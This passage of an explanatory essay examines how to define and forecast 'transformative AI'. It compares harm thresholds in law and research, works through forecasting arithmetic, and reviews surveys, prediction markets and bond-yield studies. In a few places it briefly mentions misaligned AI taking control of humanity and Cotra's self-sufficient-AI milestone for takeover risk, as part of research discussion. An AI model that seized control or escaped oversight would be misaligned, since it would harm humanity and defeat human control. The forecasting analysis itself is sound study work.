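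An earlier draft of California's law set the number at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, so the final figure of 50 is somewhat arbitrary. New York's law has the same thresholds as California's final version, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on the most advanced models.

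The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a numerical threshold for harm. As quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), the definition covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. One of the Act's examples is a chain reaction that affects "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

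| Source | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser | 15% of the world's people die within three decades | To judge when a negative transformation becomes a serious possibility |
| Carlsmith | More than $1 trillion in damage | To estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe in steps |
| California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | To make developers plan for risks and report incidents |
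| EU AI Act | Significant impact, with no number | To identify risks that providers of powerful models must manage |

Muehlhauser's death threshold is about 25 million times California's. The two are compatible, because a law has to work before the worst happens. If developers had no duties until a billion people were at risk, most dangerous incidents would go unreported, and regulators would have little chance to learn from small failures. A low threshold also makes sense for a law when the duties it triggers are fairly light, such as publishing a plan. A definition of transformative AI needs a higher threshold, because the word would be useless if it applied every time AI could kill 51 people.

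California's definition would be a poor test of transformation even with higher thresholds. It requires a single incident, so it could miss harm that builds up over twenty years. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a legal war the government fought with AI would not count, no matter how many people died.

### How much of the disaster must AI cause?

AI might not be the only cause of a catastrophe, or even the main one. A terrorist group could use a chatbot's advice to make a virus, or two governments could start a war after an AI system gave a false warning. Karnofsky's item on surveillance and weapons requires AI-centered technology to be the main cause of the change. California's law requires only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm.

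The death toll attributed to an event can depend heavily on whether the event must be the main cause or only contribute. Most of the deaths in Muehlhauser's double catastrophe came from influenza. The First World War didn't create the virus, but it helped the virus spread. The war could account for deaths amounting to 4.1% of the world's population if contributing is enough, but closer to 0.8% if it had to be the main cause.

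A better test for transformative AI than whether AI contributed to a catastrophe, or was its main cause, is whether the catastrophe would have happened, or been as large, without AI. Requiring only a contribution is too weak, because armies, hospitals and laboratories already use AI for many things, so it will probably contribute in some way to every large war or epidemic from now on. Requiring AI to be the main cause is too strict, because human decisions are arguably the main cause of any war.

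A forecaster could attribute a catastrophe to AI if AI at least doubled the chance of it. Assuming AI only ever adds to the risk, there would then be at least a 50% chance that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI. For example, if AI raises the chance of a terrible pandemic in some decade from 1% to 3%, and the pandemic happens, there is a two-thirds chance that it wouldn't have happened without AI ((3 − 1) / 3). If AI raises the chance only from 1% to 1.2%, that falls to one in six. When AI makes a disaster larger, only the extra deaths should count. If a war would have killed 5% of the world's people anyway and AI raised the toll to 20%, the forecaster should count 15%.

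Judges could only estimate these probabilities from evidence such as records of what a model told the attackers. This will be hardest for slow harms. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a review of 86 papers, concludes that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate, so there may be no particular event to investigate.

### Recoverable disasters and existential catastrophes

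An existential catastrophe either kills everyone or leaves the survivors in a condition they can never escape. Humanity can recover from most disasters. If 15% of people died and the population then grew at today's rate of a little under 1% a year, it would return to its old size in about twenty years. Those deaths could not be undone, but the catastrophe might have little effect on how people lived a century later.

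A catastrophe can be transformative without being existential. Suppose a war destroyed modern industry and medicine, and people lived as they had in 1700 for three centuries before recovering. The change would be as large as the industrial revolution and would ruin billions of lives, but it might not destroy humanity's long-term future. A permanent world dictatorship, on the other hand, could be existential even if it killed far fewer people than Muehlhauser's 15%.

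Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, describes transformative AI as a threshold beyond which civilization will either greatly speed up its growth or vanish. This definition treats extinction and a boom equally, which growth tests don't do. But it leaves out outcomes such as three centuries of poverty or a dictatorship.

The distinction also shows a limit of Jones's models, which treat the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction because each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people feel the two differ. In the first case, about 7.5 billion people survive and can have descendants, while in the second there is a 10% chance that nobody does. Giving weight to future people makes the second case worse. In Jones's later model, the recommended safety spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP if society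 also values a future population as large as today's.

The two cases would also look different to a forecaster. The deaths of 830 million people would be the worst disaster in history in absolute numbers, and everyone would know about it. But a 10% chance of extinction would pass without killing anyone nine times out of ten, and people might never agree on how large the danger had been.

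## How does counting harms change the forecast date?

AI meets a broad definition as soon as it causes any one of the qualifying changes, whether a boom, a power shift or a catastrophe. A broad milestone can therefore come before the boom or at the same time, but not after it. How much earlier it comes depends on how likely the other events are.

### The first of three events

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 3% chance that growth accelerates, a 2% chance of a large enough shift in power, and a 1% chance of a large enough catastrophe, and that the three events are independent. The chance that none happens in a given year is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 94.1%, so the chance that at least one does is 5.9%.

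The median wait is the time until an event has a 50% chance of having happened. For a yearly chance p, it is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) years.

| Event | Yearly chance | Median wait | How often it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth acceleration | 3% | 23 years | About half the time |
| Power shift | 2% | 34 years | About a third |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 69 years | About a sixth |
| Whichever comes first | 5.9% | 11 years | |

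A forecaster who switched from the growth criterion to the broad one would move the date from 23 years away to 11 without changing any belief about growth. Someone who saw only the new date would probably conclude that AI was advancing faster than expected. About half the time, the first event to meet the broad criterion wouldn't be the growth boom that many readers had in mind.

In reality, the chances would change as AI improved. If power shifts need less capable AI than a boom does, as Kokotajlo thinks is likely, they would make up more than a third of the early events.

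### When a catastrophe prevents growth

A bad enough catastrophe would stop the boom from ever happening. If we leave power shifts aside, the boom comes before such a catastrophe with a probability of about 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. The chance that the boom has arrived by year t is about 0.75 × (1 − 0.96ᵗ), which reaches 50% after about 27 years instead of 23.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance that growth ever accelerates | Median wait for growth | Median wait for growth or catastrophe |
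|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 23 years | 23 years |
| 1% | 75% | 27 years | 17 years |
| 2% | 60% | 35 years | 14 years |
| 3% | 50% | No median date | 11 years |

Catastrophe risk makes the broad date earlier and the growth date later. In the last row, the growth milestone never becomes more likely than not, while the broad milestone is 11 years away.

With a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the question "when will growth accelerate?" also has three defensible answers. The answer is 23 years if we assume that no catastrophe happens, and 27 if we include the cases where growth never accelerates. If we count only the cases where it does, half of them happen within 17 years, because catastrophes have more time to prevent a late boom than an early one. Forecasters who agree about everything could give dates ten years apart if the question doesn't specify which of the three to give.

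### Correlated events

The three events probably aren't independent, since all of them could follow from the same advances in AI. Over ten years, the invented chances are 26% for accelerating growth, 18% for a power shift and 10% for a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is 46% if the events are independent, 54% if no two happen in the same decade, and 26% if a power shift or catastrophe happens only in decades when growth accelerates.

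The closer together someone expects these events to happen, the less a broad definition changes their forecast date. Someone who expects one breakthrough to cause an economic boom, a power shift and a catastrophe within a few months of each other would give almost the same date for every milestone. The dates would be very different if they expected a long struggle for power before any boom.

One event can also make another more or less likely. A boom in one country might frighten a rival into starting a war, and a new dictator might ban the AI that would have caused a boom. These effects change the separate dates but not the broad date, because AI reaches the broad milestone when the first event happens.

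### What the date depends on besides capability

Two people could agree exactly about how fast AI will improve and still disagree by a decade about when the broad milestone will be reached, because only one of them expects a war between great powers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could delay the milestone, as could better screening of synthetic DNA orders, if it stopped someone from making a virus with AI's help.

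Good safety work would make "transformative AI" arrive later under the broad definition and sooner under the growth criterion. In the example, halving the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% raises the wait for growth or catastrophe from 17 to about 20 years, while the wait for growth falls from 27 to about 25. A government that used the broad date to measure technical progress could therefore mistake its success at preventing disasters for a slowdown in AI.

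A forecast date based on economic growth also depends on more than AI's capability. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case in which regulation blocks almost all of AI's economic effects until misaligned AI suddenly takes control from humanity. The broad milestone, which counts harms, would be reached on the day of the takeover, even though the growth milestone would never be reached.

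Forecasters also have better tools for predicting growth than for predicting harms. Davidson's model, described in his summary for Open Philanthropy, can estimate when GDP will grow by 30% a year, but not when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or whether misaligned AI would kill everyone. A forecaster could take the growth date from such a model but would have to estimate the chances of war, dictatorship and disaster another way, probably by judgment.

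### Why the profit condition doesn't carry over

Cotra's growth test removes much of this dependence on policy by assuming that people use AI wherever it is profitable. The assumption suits a test of growth because firms usually want to make money, and because their gains add up to a larger world economy.

A government, by contrast, buys missiles to deter or defeat a rival, and they may be most valuable if nobody ever fires them. If two rivals both make full use of the same AI, their gains may cancel out and leave the military balance between them unchanged, but if only one uses it, the balance could change enormously. A forecaster who assumes that everybody uses the AI would therefore miss the shift they want to date.

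Disasters fit the condition even less well, because hardly anyone profits from them. Counting only profitable uses would exclude a terrorist's virus. If a forecaster counts any use that somebody might want, AI would qualify as soon as it could help one willing person kill millions, even if safeguards kept that person from using it. Accidents fit neither version, since nobody chooses them.

A forecaster could keep the profit condition for growth but count harms only once they happen, though this can change which event comes first. Suppose AI that could bring 30% growth exists in 2032, a group uses AI to seize power in 2034, and the growth starts in 2037. Under the mixed rule, the first event is a growth acceleration in 2032. If effects count only once they happen, it is the power shift in 2034. Comparing growth with harms requires using realized impact for both.

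### How surveys ask about dates and harms

Most forecasts avoid a broad milestone by treating dates and outcomes as separate questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. One question was when machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047.

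Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which excludes wars and disasters, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", which excludes bans and slow adoption. Like the 23 years in the example, the result assumes that no catastrophe interferes, and it isn't a date for any effect on the world.

Another question asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and left out the instruction about disruption. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The missing instruction might explain a little of the gap, but a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe added only four years in the example.

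For the question on outcomes, survey respondents were told to assume that such machines will exist at some point, and then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was 5% and the mean was 9%. These estimates can't be turned into a date, because the question has no deadline. The survey has even less information about power. In it, 73% of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern, but they may have been judging how likely this was or how bad it would be.

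Answers to two other questions suggest that people don't reliably add up the ways something can happen. One asked how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The other asked only about this outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, which can't be more likely than the same outcome from AI in general. Yet 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, against 47% for the wider question. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap is small enough to be chance. Still, forecasters would do better to estimate each part of a broad milestone and combine the estimates than to guess its date directly.

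According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by March 2026. The 2047 date therefore reflects what researchers thought in 2023, before three years of very fast progress. Some groups already expected much earlier dates. Many of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were new to the field. Half of the forecasters expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance.

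### Expert panels and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey of experts in June 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first three rounds. The institute's post *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, in which AI "falls short of transformative impact". In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. None of these examples is a harm, so it isn't clear which scenario would fit a year in which AI helped to start a war.

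A reader pointed out that the percentages weren't the probabilities of the scenarios. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for events. Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 49% "moderate", and so give "rapid" no chance of being the most popular choice. Asking a panel to judge is still a sensible way to resolve a vague question.

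In 2022, the institute ran a tournament that did put a deadline on a harm. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Spread evenly over 78 years, 3% is about 0.04% a year, which would hardly move either date in the example. On those estimates, counting harms would matter only if power shifts, or catastrophes that leave survivors, were far more likely than extinction.

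METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot, run with the same institute, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters answered questions about how society would change if AI achieved certain hypothetical results. Questions like these make it easier to tell whether people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about how those abilities would affect society.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has separate questions for growth and capability. Its growth question asks when world output will first "exceed 130% of its highest level from any previous year". Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, report that only 144 people had answered it by June 2026. More than 1,900 had answered a question about when the first general AI system will appear. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding conversation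 test, control a robot and do well on tests of knowledge.

A third Metaculus question is whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters have put the chance above 95% since the fall of 2023, and they agree far more on this than on anything to do with impact. An AI-assisted coup would not count toward any of these questions. A catastrophe would affect the growth question only by making the answer later or "never".

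### Why nobody can collect on extinction

We can learn little about how likely people think human extinction is from the price of a contract on it. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2050 would pay only when its owner was no longer alive to use the money. Someone who thinks extinction has a 40% chance would still pay about as much for a contract that pays $1 if humanity survives as for a safe bond that pays $1 on the same date, because the bond would be useless after extinction too.

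Scoring forecasts with points doesn't give forecasters a reason to report their real probability of human extinction. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event probability p gets a penalty of p² if it doesn't happen. If humanity dies out, nobody will be around to score the forecast, so forecasters minimize their penalty by answering 0% whatever they believe.

One way around this is to bet on what experts will think. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a small prediction market on whether the median answer to the AI Impacts outcome question will rise above 5% in the 2024 survey. In 2026, traders put the chance at 69%. Traders can collect on this bet, but they are betting on researchers' opinions. The median was exactly 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, perhaps partly because people like round numbers, so a good trader's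 estimate might depend more on how respondents round their answers than on the risk of extinction.

Another way is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% annual interest after inflation, which someone might accept because they expect the world to end before repayment is due. If money can otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation, $100 grows to about $129 over those 13 years, so the deal is good for the borrower only if the chance of survival is below 129 / 200, or about 65%.

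### Interest rates as a forecast

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) apply this reasoning to the whole bond market in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They consider both "aligned" AI, which raises world growth above 30% a year, and "unaligned" AI, which causes human extinction. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or dead, so either belief should push up real (after-inflation) interest rates.

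In the simplest version of the standard theory, the real interest rate is roughly

r = ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ, as in Jones's models, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and g is 2%, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%, and so would a 28% yearly chance of extinction.

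Investors who were merely unsure would move the rate much less. If they saw a 20% chance that growth would jump to 30% after ten years and otherwise stay at 2%, a 30-year bond would lose about a fifth of its value today, because in the boom people would be so rich that its payment would be worth almost nothing to them. Its yearly rate would rise from 3.0% to about 3.8%. A 20% chance of extinction within those 30 years would have almost exactly the same effect. A 50% chance of either would raise the rate to about 5.4%.

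The interest rate therefore behaves like a forecast of a broad milestone that includes both growth and extinction, and we can't tell from it which one investors expect. It also leaves out much of what people mean by a power shift. A coup would raise the rate if investors expected the new rulers to take their savings, but not if the rulers paid the country's debts and the economy kept growing at 3%.

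When Chow and colleagues first published the argument online in January 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the market was badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also proposed looking at interest rates, and expected them to be high whether AGI was good or bad.

The link between growth and interest rates has some support. In bond data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates came before faster growth. They also found a link between expected growth and real rates in surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. But the forecasters didn't expect growth anywhere near 30% in any of those countries, so applying the theory to growth that fast means extrapolating far beyond the evidence.

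Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't one thing, since it matters, for example, who gets richer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the summary of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which AI can do most human work. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may enrich shareholders while the people whose savings set the price of bonds gain little or lose income. Those savers may then want to save more.

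### What bond yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tested how investors react to news about AI. The July 2026 version of their study examines US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the simple theory, yields should rise if good news about AI makes investors expect either a boom or extinction.

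Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. To separate good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier or later around each release. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and yields did not rise around the other 13.

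With so few events, the overall decline could be due to chance. It was statistically significant over 15 trading days on each side of a release, even after a correction for testing many bonds, but not over 30 days on each side. The result for good-news releases was stronger and kept the same direction when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three dates.

The simple theory can explain the declines only if investors held implausible beliefs. On average, each release would have had to lower expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in the chance of an extreme outcome adds up to about 2.9 points. Investors would therefore have had to start in 2022 with at least a 2.9% yearly chance of such an outcome, or about 59% over 30 years, and then come to think it much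 less likely as AI improved. The growth explanation is not much more plausible, because a total fall of about 1.5 points would wipe out most of the growth normally expected in a rich country.

Andrews and Farboodi could also rule out extinction and abundance as the whole explanation. Either outcome would make both ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds useless, so if either became more likely, bonds of both kinds that pay on the same date should lose value in the same proportion. But the ratio between their prices changed around the releases, so something else must have affected them too.

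Other economists have proposed explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields even though investors expect faster growth. An AI boom could enrich wealthy people who save most of their gains. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), question whether investors have become gloomier about growth, and suggest that faster growth would make government bonds safer by helping the government pay its debts. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear change around the releases. Any explanation also has to account for Björkegren's finding, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

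These results make low interest rates unreliable evidence that investors expect neither a boom nor a disaster. If good news about AI can lower yields, rates might be low even when investors strongly expect transformative AI. Investors do seem to react to new AI models, but nobody can use interest rates to estimate when transformative AI will arrive until economists agree on which way a boom should move them.

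## Should one milestone cover every kind of impact?

A broad milestone has the same weakness as interest rates, because nobody can tell from the date alone whether to expect a boom, a coup or a catastrophe. Forecasters could avoid this by counting only growth, but that would leave out some of the most important outcomes. They could also accept the ambiguity, or forecast several milestones instead of one.

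### Counting only growth

Economic growth is harder to dispute than a political change such as a president becoming a dictator. Countries already calculate GDP under shared international rules and publish it regularly, so two forecasters who disagree today can find out later who was right. Historians have also estimated output for past centuries, which lets people compare an AI boom with the industrial revolution. Governments sometimes exaggerate their growth, but it would be hard to fake a world economy growing at 30% a year.

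In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend GDP growth as a proxy even for people who don't think GDP is the right thing to measure. They argue that a change in the growth rate is a good sign of whatever fundamental economic change someone cares about, and that it is hard to trigger by accident. The industrial revolution accelerated growth, but the internet "barely had any impact on GDP". Their claim covers only economic change, so it doesn't support using growth as a proxy for coups or wars.

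Defining transformative AI by economic growth doesn't mean ignoring its military, political, lock-in and catastrophic effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues want economists to study power and safety too, but they don't use the word "transformative" for them.

Growth figures arrive late and leave things out. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) expect economic statistics to show a transformation "only with long lags", because statisticians first have to update their categories and sometimes their concepts. In May 2025, about 15.5 million people paid for OpenAI's standard subscription, while some 400 million used its services every week. GDP includes the subscriptions but not most of the benefit to everyone else. Coyle and Poquiz also imagine modern industrial statistics being collected in the age of steam. They would have shown factories buying more engines and selling more cotton,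 but showing that people had started working in factories would have required counts of factories and urban textile workers.

Better statistics would help, and Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes a widespread consensus in favor of them. Gaps in the statistics matter less when the threshold is high. If AI provided free services that grew to be worth 10% of output over ten years, and statisticians missed them all, they would understate growth by about one percentage point a year. That error wouldn't hide a 30% boom, but it could easily hide the rise in productivity growth from 1% to 3% that might satisfy the economists' test.

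It is more worrying that AI might become extremely capable without ever meeting a high growth threshold. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In its "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, economists expected American growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth.

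Someone who prefers the growth criterion could reply that this wouldn't be another industrial revolution. Karger and colleagues point out that all three figures have precedents, such as growth after the Second World War and the share of adults in the workforce before most women took paid jobs. That reply is fair for the economy, but it doesn't work for a permanent dictatorship or human extinction.

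### Counting every large change

The case for a broad criterion starts with what the term was for. If it was meant to pick out the effects of AI that matter most, a definition that leaves out extinction has failed. Kokotajlo considers the objection that world output is at least concrete and easy to measure. He replies that he would rather have an imprecise definition of what people care about than a precise definition of something else. He also hopes for better proxies, and thinks the market value of the leading AI projects would be one. (It would still be a poor guide to coups, which can succeed without making any company more valuable.)

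A broad criterion can also include harms that nobody thought to list. Dafoe's research agenda lists the erosion of values through competition as one of four sources of catastrophic risk. Companies and governments might keep giving up things they care about because they would otherwise fall behind rivals who did. This could ruin the future without a war, a coup or a death that could be blamed on AI, so a forecaster who tracked only those events would miss it.

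The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has used a broad scale. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10, which adds up to a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's.

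People can apply a word as broad as "transformative" to almost anything. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite publications from 2018 in which the consulting firm Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House described AI as already transforming finance, the world or American life. They propose grading the changes, from "narrowly transformative" to "radically transformative". This keeps small changes out of the top grade, but a coup and a cure for cancer could still get the same grade.

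A broad milestone also may not distinguish good impacts from bad ones. An impact at level 10 could mean the end of disease or the end of humanity. The panel dealt with this by asking separately whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. About 58% of experts thought so, compared with 42% of the public. That helps, but the published averages don't show whether the experts who expect the largest impact are mostly hopeful or mostly frightened. To find out, the panel would have to ask separately how likely a very large good impact and a very large bad impact are.

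### Forecasting several milestones

Asking those questions separately is a step toward separate milestones for capability, growth, military balance, political control and survival. Much recent work makes similar distinctions implicitly. *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, treats growth and extinction as separate possible results of the same capable machines.

Asking separate questions shows where people disagree. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they expect highly capable AI to affect it differently, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The researchers could not have discovered this by asking each expert for only one date.

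They can also expose gaps between milestones that sound similar. The expert panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, experts gave a 25% chance that this agreement comes by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20%, well below the 35% chance of an agriculture-sized impact by 2040. The comparison is rough because it mixes medians with an average, but it suggests that many experts think AI could transform the world before it meets the panel's demanding definition of AGI. They also may not have checked whether their answers were consistent.

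Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked the same panel separate questions about harm. It asked how likely it is that a catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's people, first from any cause and then directly because of AI. It also asked whether countries among the ten largest economies will slide into authoritarianism. For many of the questions, forecasters had to assume a particular pace of AI progress, which helps show how much of the danger they attribute to AI.

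Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report made the growth test popular, now also recommends choosing milestones by purpose. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026) proposes one for people who worry about AI takeover. It is reached when AI systems, together with their chips, power plants and robots, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AI that killed everyone before that point would also destroy itself. Cotra thinks AI might reach this milestone within five years and more likely than not will within ten. But AI might take control while it still needs people for physical work, so even a milestone chosen for this purpose could come too late.

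Several milestones mean several thresholds to argue about. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The post describes three stages for any industry:

- **Adequacy:** AI can keep producing something, however badly, with no people involved.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow the industry down more than losing all the people.
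- **Supremacy:** the industry would produce more if the people left.

Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to the production of AI hardware, which makes six milestones, not counting any for coups or wars. Some would be hard to observe. For example, no company would hand its research over to AI that was barely adequate, so nobody would see when AI first became able to take over.

Thresholds can also become outdated. The Institute for Law & AI's review describes American export controls from the 1990s that applied to computers above a certain speed. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to raise the limit six times in a decade.

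But a broad milestone also needs thresholds. Someone has to decide how large a coup or catastrophe must be to count, and grouping every kind of impact under one name makes those decisions harder to see.

Planners who ask for a single date have a stronger objection, because they may have one budget and one deadline. But they can work out a combined date from separate forecasts, as long as the forecasters also say how likely the events are to happen together. In the earlier example, yearly chances of 3% for a boom, 2% for a power shift and 1% for a catastrophe gave a 5.9% chance that at least one would happen. Chances of 1%, 1% and 4% also give 5.9%. A planner who knows only the combined figure can't tell which set of chances produced it, even though catastrophe is four times as likely in the second.

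### Six cases under four tests

The choice of definition matters most where the tests disagree. In the table below, the growth criterion is Cotra's tenfold acceleration, and the intermediate bar is Dafoe's definition. The next column uses a broad criterion but requires a change as large as the industrial revolution, and the last requires only that no motivated group could undo the change. The table includes the Black Death, although it wasn't a technology, because a good measure of size should still work on it. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on judgment.

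| Case | Growth criterion | Intermediate bar | Broad, at industrial-revolution scale | Practically irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European expansion to 1700 | No, world growth had not risen tenfold. | Yes, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. | Perhaps, if deciding who would dominate the world is a large enough change.* | Yes, nobody could have restored the Americas of 1491. |
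| The Black Death | No, it brought no such acceleration. | Yes, it killed roughly a tenth of the world's people. | No, it left no lasting change of that size. | Probably not, since populations recovered, although the dead did not.* |
| Nuclear weapons | No, the postwar boom had other causes. | Yes, they changed relations between great powers. | Probably not, unless someone fights a large nuclear war.* | Yes, people will still know how to build them. |
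| The internet | No, it barely affected output. | Perhaps, but it changed daily life more than incomes or governments.* | No, health, wealth and freedom changed far less than after 1800. | Yes, too much now depends on it. |
| A lasting world dictatorship with 3% growth | No, growth would be ordinary. | Yes, nearly everyone would lose political power. | Yes, it would undo the spread of democracy since 1800. | Yes, unless the rulers count as a group that could undo it.* |
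| AI as of December 2026 | No, it has added only a fraction of a point to American growth. | Probably, because the definition covers what AI "could lead to".* | No, nothing that large has happened yet. | Probably, because people have copies of many models.* |

Nothing in the table meets the growth criterion, so the criterion doesn't distinguish a permanent world dictatorship from the internet. The growth column has no asterisks only because the threshold is so high. On the figures Kokotajlo used, world growth in 1700 was four times the usual earlier rate, but less than three times the rate in some earlier centuries. If growth only had to triple, whether 1700 qualified would depend on which of these earlier rates a forecaster treated as normal.

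Irreversibility has the opposite problem as a criterion, because nearly everything meets it. It also covers two different situations. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that getting rid of electricity now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life, because hospitals and trade depend on it. Nuclear weapons are irreversible because governments can't forget they exist. AI in 2026 looks more like nuclear weapons in this respect. If every model disappeared tomorrow, a lot of work would slow down, but most people would get by as they did in 2020, and engineers would still know how to build new models.

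The verdict on nuclear weapons depends on whether potential impact counts. For decades they could have destroyed modern civilization, so counting potential would probably put them on the scale of the industrial revolution. The table lists them as "probably not" because it scores past events by what happened. The intermediate bar treats AI more generously, and a forecaster who counted only what AI has already done would probably change the verdict on AI to no.

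The broad criterion at industrial-revolution scale separates the cases best. The dictatorship meets it, the internet and the Black Death don't, and historians could reasonably disagree about the doubtful cases. But the dictatorship is easy to classify only because it is listed in the table as lasting, which nobody could know in its first year.

### Which definition suits which purpose?

For economic policy, the growth criterion is a sensible start because growth affects tax revenue, interest rates and pensions, but it isn't enough by itself. In the "rapid" scenario, experts attributed about half of the fall in the workforce to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs, even though growth stayed at a rate Americans have seen before. Agrawal and colleagues summarize work by Athey and Morton on countries that import AI from powerful foreign companies. Workers there could lose their jobs while the companies'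 high prices reduce what everyone can buy, so a country could be worse off even though AI had made it more productive. A finance ministry should therefore track employment, wages and ownership as well as output.

Defense planners need to know about a threat before it changes the balance of power, so they need milestones for capability as well as for military effects. METR's *AGI* quotes a 1997 definition of AGI from international security, which required AI to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. That definition is far more useful to a general than a growth rate is. But Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Ding that putting AI to use widely matters more than inventing it, and add that knowledge of how to build models spreads too quickly for any country to keep a lead. If they are right, planners should also track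 how rivals use AI. Planners should settle their definitions before comparing countries, because a study cited by the Institute for Law & AI found that the choice of what counts as AI research affects which country seems to be ahead.

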